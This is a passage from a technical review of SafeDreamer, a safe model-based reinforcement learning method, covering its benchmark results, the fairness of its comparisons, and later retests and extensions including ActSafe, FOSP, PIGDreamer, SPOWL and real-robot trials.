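The main comparison covers five tasks with image input: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. Huang and colleagues ran each method five times and recorded the scores after 2 million steps. SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. An earlier version of the paper, with only 1 million steps on two of the tasks, reported a reduction of 90.5%.

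SafeDreamer's cost was 94.3% lower than LAMBDA's, so LAMBDA's cost was about 17.5 times SafeDreamer's and probably well above the limit of 2. The costs of LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both fell during training and then leveled off, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate world models.

On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of plain DreamerV3, which ignores cost, while keeping its cost near zero. The PointPush1 result is more surprising because LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both failed on that task in their original tests. The rearranged cameras and the rear view may have helped, since As and colleagues traced LAMBDA's failure to a box that blocked the view.

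MBPPO-Lagrangian needs state vectors, so Huang and colleagues tested it separately on two Goal tasks. The rewards of MBPPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian stopped rising once their costs began to fall, but SafeDreamer's reward kept rising while its cost dropped.

Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its model, so it had no model error. On PointGoal1 it reached almost zero cost with high reward, but it struggled to stay safe on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where obstacles are denser or move. They attribute this to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic. That can't fully explain the result, because OSRP also plans without a cost critic. The simulator-based planner also sampled only 150 sequences per round, compared with SafeDreamer's 500, because the simulator is slow to run.

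Of the three variants, OSRP-Lag was the safest during training in the earlier version of the paper, with a cost rate 33.3% below that of OSRP and 30.4% below that of BSRP-Lag. BSRP-Lag acts fastest, and Huang and colleagues chose it for three further environments. OSRP is the simplest, and it is the variant they provide for state-vector input in the code they released in April 2024.

### Racing and driving

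The further environments are driving tasks. In FormulaOne, the robot starts each episode at one of seven checkpoints and has to drive around a racetrack without touching barriers or fences. In Car-Racing, the agent incurs a cost when the car skids. In MetaDrive, a car has to reach its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road.

| Environment | BSRP-Lag | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
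| FormulaOne | Reward 25.3, cost 0.43 | DreamerV3: reward 32.2, cost 56.4 |
| Car-Racing | Reward 763.1, cost 0.04 | DreamerV3: reward 775.1, cost 580.1 |
| MetaDrive | Arrived in 100% of drives, cost 2.2 | PPO with reward shaping: arrived in 72%, cost 14.1 |

In Car-Racing, the agent avoided nearly all skidding and lost less than 2% of the reward. In FormulaOne, driving safely reduced the reward by about a fifth. Both comparisons are with DreamerV3, which does not try to avoid safety violations, so they measure how much reward the agent gave up for safety but not whether another safe method would have done as well.

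The MetaDrive result comes from 10 test drives on the road the car had trained on, though the other vehicles started in different places each time. The competing method was also weak, a standard model-free algorithm with safety built into its reward. Huang and colleagues observed that the car had learned to stop in front of dense traffic and move on when it thinned.

Car-Racing is the only task that connects SafeDreamer to CAP. Huang and colleagues used CAP's cost function for this task but did not run CAP. CAP's return of 21.7 in its own paper and SafeDreamer's 763.1 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Neither paper's results show which method is better.

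### How fair the comparison was

Huang and colleagues took some care to treat the methods equally. All methods used the same cameras, and the model-free ones had larger networks than usual, with four hidden layers of 512 units instead of two of 64. However, several other choices favored SafeDreamer.

The cost limit matters most. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC were designed and tuned for a limit of 25, and Huang and colleagues ran them at 2. LAMBDA's original costs of 9 to 23 came from runs where it was allowed up to 25, so we can't tell from them how low it could go with suitable settings. MBPPO-Lagrangian had a similar problem. Its factor $\beta$, which tightens the limit on imagined sequences, stayed at the 0.02 that Jayant and Bhatnagar had chosen for a limit of 18. At a limit of 2, the method has to keep the predicted cost of an imagined sequence under 0.04, which may be part of the reason its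 reward stopped rising.

Huang and colleagues also changed how many times each action is repeated. Hogewind and colleagues had followed LAMBDA in repeating each action twice, but in the comparison both methods repeated each action four times, as SafeDreamer does. This makes steering near obstacles coarser and halves the number of decisions an agent can learn from in 2 million steps, from 1 million to 500,000. For Safe SLAC, Huang and colleagues also changed the length of the stored sequences used in training, which had been 10.

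It is also unclear which default learning rate Hogewind and colleagues intended for Safe SLAC's multiplier. Their text gives 0.000002, but their table of settings gives 0.0002, which is a hundred times higher. Huang and colleagues list the higher value. Hogewind and colleagues found training sensitive to this rate. Tripling it from 0.000002 to 0.000006 made Safe SLAC much safer on DoggoGoal1 but lowered its reward.

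If 0.0002 was a misprint, Safe SLAC's multiplier changed far too fast. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the OmniSafe library's algorithms, a high learning rate tends to lower reward, while a low one tends to let the agent exceed the cost limit. A misprint would therefore explain a low reward for Safe SLAC better than it would explain the method's high cost.

The comparison also mixes two generations of world model. BSRP-Lag uses nearly the same training penalty as LAMBDA and also imagines 15 steps ahead, but it is built on DreamerV3 instead of DreamerV1. Huang and colleagues did not test LAMBDA on DreamerV3, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the newer base. The online variants differ more from LAMBDA, so their low cost is better evidence for the planning method.

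LAMBDA and Safe SLAC would still be unlikely to match SafeDreamer at a limit of 2, because the gap in cost was so large. The size of the gap is less certain, and the main comparison has no scores at the usual limit of 25. Scores from earlier papers can't be substituted, because the rear camera gives every agent information that LAMBDA and Safe SLAC did not have in their original tests.

### The limits that Huang and colleagues found

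Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer's components by changing or removing them one at a time. When they removed the image reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall at all, apparently because the model's latent state no longer held enough information about hazards in the image. On PointGoal2, a larger set of discrete codes led to lower cost. Both results suggest that SafeDreamer's safety depends on how detailed its latent state is.

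Huang and colleagues also published videos in which the model is given 25 frames and then predicts the next 45 steps from the actions alone. It predicts turns around obstacles and, in one clip, the appearance of crates that had been out of view. The videos are examples and don't measure how often the model misses a hazard.

Because unsafe steps are rare, a cost predictor can have a low error while missing many of them. Huang and colleagues tried giving unsafe steps more weight in the loss and found that this could bring cost down faster. They recommend tuning the weight for each environment, since the right value depends on how common unsafe events are. Lowering the cost limit also brought cost closer to zero on both Goal tasks, but on PointGoal1 it tended to reduce reward. SafeDreamer still trades some reward for safety, though less than model-free methods do.

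Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-step horizon is a limit. If a robot needs to react to a hazard more than 15 steps ahead, the safety test cannot ensure zero cost, so they added the multiplier in OSRP-Lag. The multiplier depends on the cost critic, which they had left out of the test because of its errors. A longer horizon would need more computation at every decision, and the search is already slow. BSRP-Lag avoids the search but also removes the check on each plan before the robot acts.

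SafeDreamer learns every task from scratch. Huang and colleagues name this as its main limitation and suggest training one world model on stored data from many tasks. Learning each task separately takes a lot of computing time. In *Model Card for SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues report about 50,000 hours of graphics card time for a release of more than 80 trained models covering 20 tasks. They expect these models to need further training before they work on a new task.

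All of the experiments were run in simulation, where the simulator flags every unsafe step for the agent. SafeDreamer needs that signal to train its cost predictor. On a physical robot, someone would have to detect unsafe steps with sensors or label them by hand, and the robot would have to have some real collisions to learn what they look like.

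## Later work: retests, extensions and real robots

At least four later papers test SafeDreamer as a baseline, and three of them share no author with the original paper. Two of the four also extend its design. Results across the four mostly confirm SafeDreamer's low final cost but differ on how much reward it achieves.

### A retest with state vectors

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Artem Latyshev, Gregory Gorbov and Aleksandr Panov compared SafeDreamer with their own method, SPOWL. They trained every method for 5 million steps on state vectors instead of images. They also ran TD-MPC2, the planning algorithm that SPOWL extends. It ignores cost, so its score shows roughly how much reward is available.

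| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | TD-MPC2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 27.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 27.9 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 0 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 61.0 |

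Latyshev and colleagues conclude that SafeDreamer has very few violations but gives up a lot of reward. The scores show the loss of reward more clearly than the safety. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer's cost was well above its usual limit of 2, though a few bad runs may explain that. The PointPush1 cost averaged 7.3 with a spread of 10.4, as three runs with costs of 0, 0 and 22 would give. On the other five tasks, SafeDreamer's cost stayed under 2, but it earned less than a fifth of TD-MPC2's reward.

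The result on AntGoal1, a task for another four-legged robot, probably reflects the software more than the method. Latyshev and colleagues report that SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and this task can end sooner. Yet they also list a cost rate of 0.0218 for SafeDreamer on this task, or about 109,000 unsafe steps, so it must have collected some data. The minimum length may come from how the program cuts experience into training sequences. In *PIGDreamer*, Dongchi Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report using 16-step sequences in their own SafeDreamer runs. They also trained SafeDreamer on two Ant tasks from another benchmark, Guard. It did poorly on one but earned a reward of 10.67 at a cost of 0.93 on the other, so it can learn to control such a robot.

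The low reward on PointGoal1 also seems specific to this setup. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained SafeDreamer on the same task from images and reached a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 in a tenth of the steps. They used OSRP, the variant that Weidong Huang and colleagues released for state vectors. If Latyshev and colleagues ran that release, the gap probably comes from differences in input and settings.

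DoggoGoal1 is stronger evidence against SafeDreamer, which stagnated there while TD-MPC2 learned the task from the same inputs. Latyshev and colleagues point out that Dreamer-based methods perform poorly in large continuous spaces. But they did not run DreamerV3 without a cost limit, so either the world model or the safety mechanism could be at fault. They also write that model-free methods learned the task, although their table lists a reward of 0 for every safe model-free method.

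### What a fixed threshold does

In another experiment, Latyshev and colleagues added a fixed safety threshold like SafeDreamer's to SPOWL's world model and measured each plan's cost in two ways. When they counted only the costs of the next 3 steps, the agent needed a very small threshold to stay safe, and its reward fell. When they added the cost critic's forecast, the estimates started out high because the early policy was unsafe, so few plans passed and the agent hardly explored until the estimates had fallen below the threshold.

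SPOWL computes its thresholds instead of fixing them in advance. It samples plans from a policy trained to be safe and uses their average predicted reward and cost as the thresholds. If those averages are 5 for reward and 0.4 for cost, a plan with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.3 passes, while a plan with a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5 fails because its cost is too high. Before acting, SPOWL also uses its critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's own choice, and it follows the plan only if that action is at least as good on both reward and cost. Over 60% of its actions came from plans.

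This gave SPOWL far more reward but did not make training safer overall, as SafeDreamer had the lower cost rate on five of the seven tasks. Latyshev and colleagues name early violations as a limitation of SPOWL.

Training SPOWL to reconstruct its observations lowered reward without improving safety. For SafeDreamer, removing image reconstruction had kept cost from falling at all. Both results can hold because a state vector already contains the distances to hazards.

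### Retests with images

The tests by Cao and colleagues give the clearest outside support for SafeDreamer's original results. After 500,000 steps of learning from images, SafeDreamer's cost was under 2 on four of five tasks. On the fifth, PointButton1, moving obstacles brought the cost to 5.5.

In their ActSafe experiments, As and colleagues, who also developed LAMBDA, compared it with BSRP-Lag, SafeDreamer's background variant, at the usual cost limit of 25. BSRP-Lag generally did worse on both safety and reward. This reverses the original ranking, in which SafeDreamer matched LAMBDA's reward at a much lower cost under a limit of 2.

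Several differences could explain the reversal. As and colleagues fixed the ratio of network updates to environment steps for all methods, and they didn't test the online variants. They also began with 200,000 steps in which no method had to avoid unsafe events. SafeDreamer had not been tuned for the limit they used, and LAMBDA had not been tuned for the limit in the original comparison. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the ranking depends on the limit.

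Dongchi Huang and colleagues also ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC with image inputs and again found that both exceeded a limit of 2. However, they kept the original comparison's action repeat of four and its high learning rate for Safe SLAC's multiplier, and Chunhe Xia co-authored both papers. Their test therefore repeats the earlier result without removing the doubts about its fairness.

In the paper's timings, SafeDreamer took an average of 27.5 hours to run 2 million steps on one A100 graphics card, against about 33 for LAMBDA. The five times listed for Safe SLAC average about 22 hours, although the paper gives their average as 17.7. SafeDreamer therefore doesn't take unusually long to run for a method of this kind.

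### Extra information during training

PIGDreamer addresses a robot's limited view of its surroundings. During training, but not afterward, it uses the simulator's data on the location of every hazard, including those out of the robot's view. It learns one world model from images and a second from the simulator's hidden state, and runs them side by side for 15 imagined steps. The critics take both latent states as input, while the policy takes only the image-based one, which training pushes to resemble a version that includes the hidden information.

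Dongchi Huang and colleagues treat SafeDreamer as the version of their method without this extra information. The two methods scored as follows on the Guard tasks.

| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | PIGDreamer reward | PIGDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with hazards | 2.54 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 0.92 |
| Ant with ghosts | 10.67 | 0.93 | 15.76 | 2.28 |
| Humanoid with hazards | 0.34 | 10.80 | 2.09 | 10.56 |

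PIGDreamer earned 136% more reward on average but took 28% longer to train. Nearly two-thirds of the reward gain came from the first task. Average cost rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.59. The extra information helped the robots move toward their goals more than it helped them avoid hazards.

Dongchi Huang and colleagues describe PIGDreamer's cost on Safety-Gymnasium as near zero, but their results vary. In a comparison with model-free methods, its cost exceeded the limit of 2 on three of four tasks and reached 12.5 on PointButton1, where its reward was 9.6. In another comparison in the same paper, its cost on PointButton1 was 2.01 and its reward was 5.97. They do not explain the difference. They report that PIGDreamer failed to beat SafeDreamer on this task, and that even an agent with direct access to the hidden information did no better.

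The PIGDreamer paper also includes a proof that an agent without hidden information underestimates risk, but the proof doesn't hold for an agent that tries to avoid cost. It compares the best values an agent could reach with and without seeing the full state, taking the maximum over actions in both cases. This is correct for reward, since knowing more can only help, but for cost it describes an agent that looks for the most dangerous action. An agent that wants to avoid cost would take the minimum, which reverses the inequality, so the case for PIGDreamer rests on its experiments.

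### Staying safe while learning

SafeDreamer has to make mistakes before its cost predictor becomes useful. ActSafe tries to prevent this by extending LAMBDA's cautious estimate of cost from training to exploration. In the idealized algorithm, a new policy $\pi$ may join the set of safe policies only if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J^C(\pi', p) + D(\pi, \pi') \le b.$$

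The first term is the highest cost of $\pi'$ under any plausible model. The second, $D$, bounds how much the cost could rise when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. With a limit of 25 and a first term of 15, a new policy qualifies if $D$ is at most 10. As the agent gathers data, fewer models remain plausible, so the first term falls and more policies qualify.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries has an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, random noise of a known form, and dynamics that can be captured by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a reliable error range with each prediction. It also assumes that the cost changes gradually with the robot's state and action. The benchmark's usual cost doesn't meet this condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 on contact.

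The practical version keeps the main ideas but not the guarantee. It replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural world models and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the models disagree, much as CAP does. It handles the constraint with an optimizer designed to stay inside the limit, though As and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally meet one of the optimizer's conditions. The agent has no safe policy to start from. It uses the 200,000 unrestricted steps to calibrate its model, and As and colleagues assume that a real robot could collect such data under supervision.

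After that stage, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and a model-free method, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. With the four-legged Doggo robot, it again stayed safe and earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. When As and colleagues replaced ActSafe's optimizer with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, the agent broke the limit during learning, even with the same initial data.

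### Starting from recorded data

FOSP reduces the need for risky practice by learning first from recorded experience. Cao and colleagues kept SafeDreamer's world model, including its cost predictor, but changed how the policy learns. They estimate the probability $u(s)$ that the agent will break a safety constraint at some point after state $s$, and use it to weigh reward against cost:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-u(s))\,V^R(s) - u(s)\,V^C(s)\big],$$

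where $V^R$ and $V^C$ are the expected future reward and cost. When $u$ is 0.1, the policy mostly pursues reward. When $u$ is 0.9, it mostly tries to get back to safety. (The full version adds a Lagrangian penalty and keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior.)

Once real interaction begins, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and FOSP chooses between them at random, giving a higher probability to the one with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. How much higher is unclear. Cao and colleagues list a temperature of 10, which in their formula would give the better action at most about a 55% chance, so the listed value may be the inverse of the one they used.

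The table gives reward and then cost, each after 500,000 steps of real interaction.

| Task | SafeDreamer from scratch | FOSP from scratch | FOSP after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 20.1, 0.6 | 14.7, 2.7 | 21.5, 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 12.4, 5.5 | 10.6, 6.9 | 18.1, 2.1 |
| PointPush1 | 8.1, 0.7 | 1.4, 2.5 | 13.2, 0.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.0, 1.7 | 9.5, 4.8 | 13.5, 0.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 11.2, 0.3 | 8.7, 2.1 | 14.5, 0.1 |

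Pretrained FOSP beat SafeDreamer on every task, but without pretraining it did worse than SafeDreamer on both reward and cost in every task, so its advantage depends on the recorded data used for pretraining. A third of those data came from a policy that Cao and colleagues had trained with SafeDreamer for 1.5 million steps, and another third came from an unsafe DreamerV3 policy trained for as many steps. The comparison does not count the training of these two policies.

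Pretraining alone did not make SafeDreamer perform as well as FOSP. Cao and colleagues pretrained SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant on the same data and then trained it online. Its average cost was 1.01, compared with 0.54 for FOSP, and it earned less reward on all five tasks.

The recordings also have to include accidents. When trained only on safe data, the world model learned to always predict zero cost, and the resulting policy earned high rewards but often broke the constraints. Training only on unsafe data made the policy too cautious to do the task.

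### From simulation to robot arms

None of these studies trains SafeDreamer in a simulator and then runs it on a physical robot. As and colleagues came closest to testing such a transfer with ActSafe, but only in simulation. After 300,000 steps, they changed the robot's motor gearing and the floor's damping to imitate the differences between a simulator and a real robot. Without its uncertainty penalty and special optimizer, ActSafe did not always stay safe after the change. The penalty sometimes reduced reward, so a less accurate simulator may mean giving up more performance for safety.

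Cao and colleagues used a physical robot and avoided the transfer problem by training on data from that robot. Their Franka arm had to touch a target without hitting obstacles in a 25-centimeter square, guided by one fixed camera and the position of its hand. An operator steered it through 200 recorded attempts, 50 of which included a collision, and the team manually labeled the unsafe steps.

They then tested FOSP on three new arrangements, with differently shaped obstacles, a different target or more obstacles, and ran 20 tests on each. Before fine-tuning, the arm collided in 32 of the 60 tests and reached the target in 18. After 40 fine-tuning steps, it did clearly better, colliding in 14 and reaching the target in 35. While it was learning, it collided in 25 of 60 tests, which contradicts an appendix to the same paper that describes FOSP as learning with no violations.

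SafeDreamer ran on this arm too, with the same pretraining and fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues report that SafeDreamer sometimes hit obstacles even when it completed the task, but they give no rates, so the size of FOSP's advantage on hardware is unknown. They also found FOSP unstable and sensitive to its learning rate. It did poorly when something blocked the camera's view, and they don't consider it ready for moving obstacles or real-time control.

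*SafeDojo* (2026), by a team from Peking University and four other institutions, applies the same general idea to vision-language-action models, a much larger kind of robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For its world model, SafeDojo adapts Wan 2.2, a video generator, to predict what the camera would show after each group of eight movements. It cites SafeDreamer but does not build on SafeDreamer's world model or run it as a baseline.

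SafeDojo uses one network to estimate from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the cost of the whole attempt, so even a short contact can exceed the limit of 0.2. For example, four steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere give a cost of 0.25. SafeDojo simulates 16 attempts at a time, favors those with more success and less cost than the rest, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet the limit.

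The team measured safe success, the share of attempts that complete the task without any collision. On 16 simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo reached 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method, SafeVLA. The two were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%, when the obstacles were moved into the robot's path, an arrangement it had not trained on.

On physical Franka robots, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts across five tasks, and 70% without a collision. Both averages were the highest among the methods tested, though the team warns that the number of trials was modest. All the examples of collisions came from simulation, and the team added only 50 collision-free demonstrations for each real task. This is the best evidence among these studies that a robot can learn about danger in a simulator and use that knowledge on hardware, which would remove the need to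 cause real collisions on purpose.

Model error also remains a problem for SafeDojo. In an ablation on one simulated task, the safe success rate was 36% when the networks judged attempts only from predicted future states, and 48% when they used the current state and the proposed movements. The paper also lists the build-up of errors over long sequences and the use of yes-or-no contact labels as limitations.
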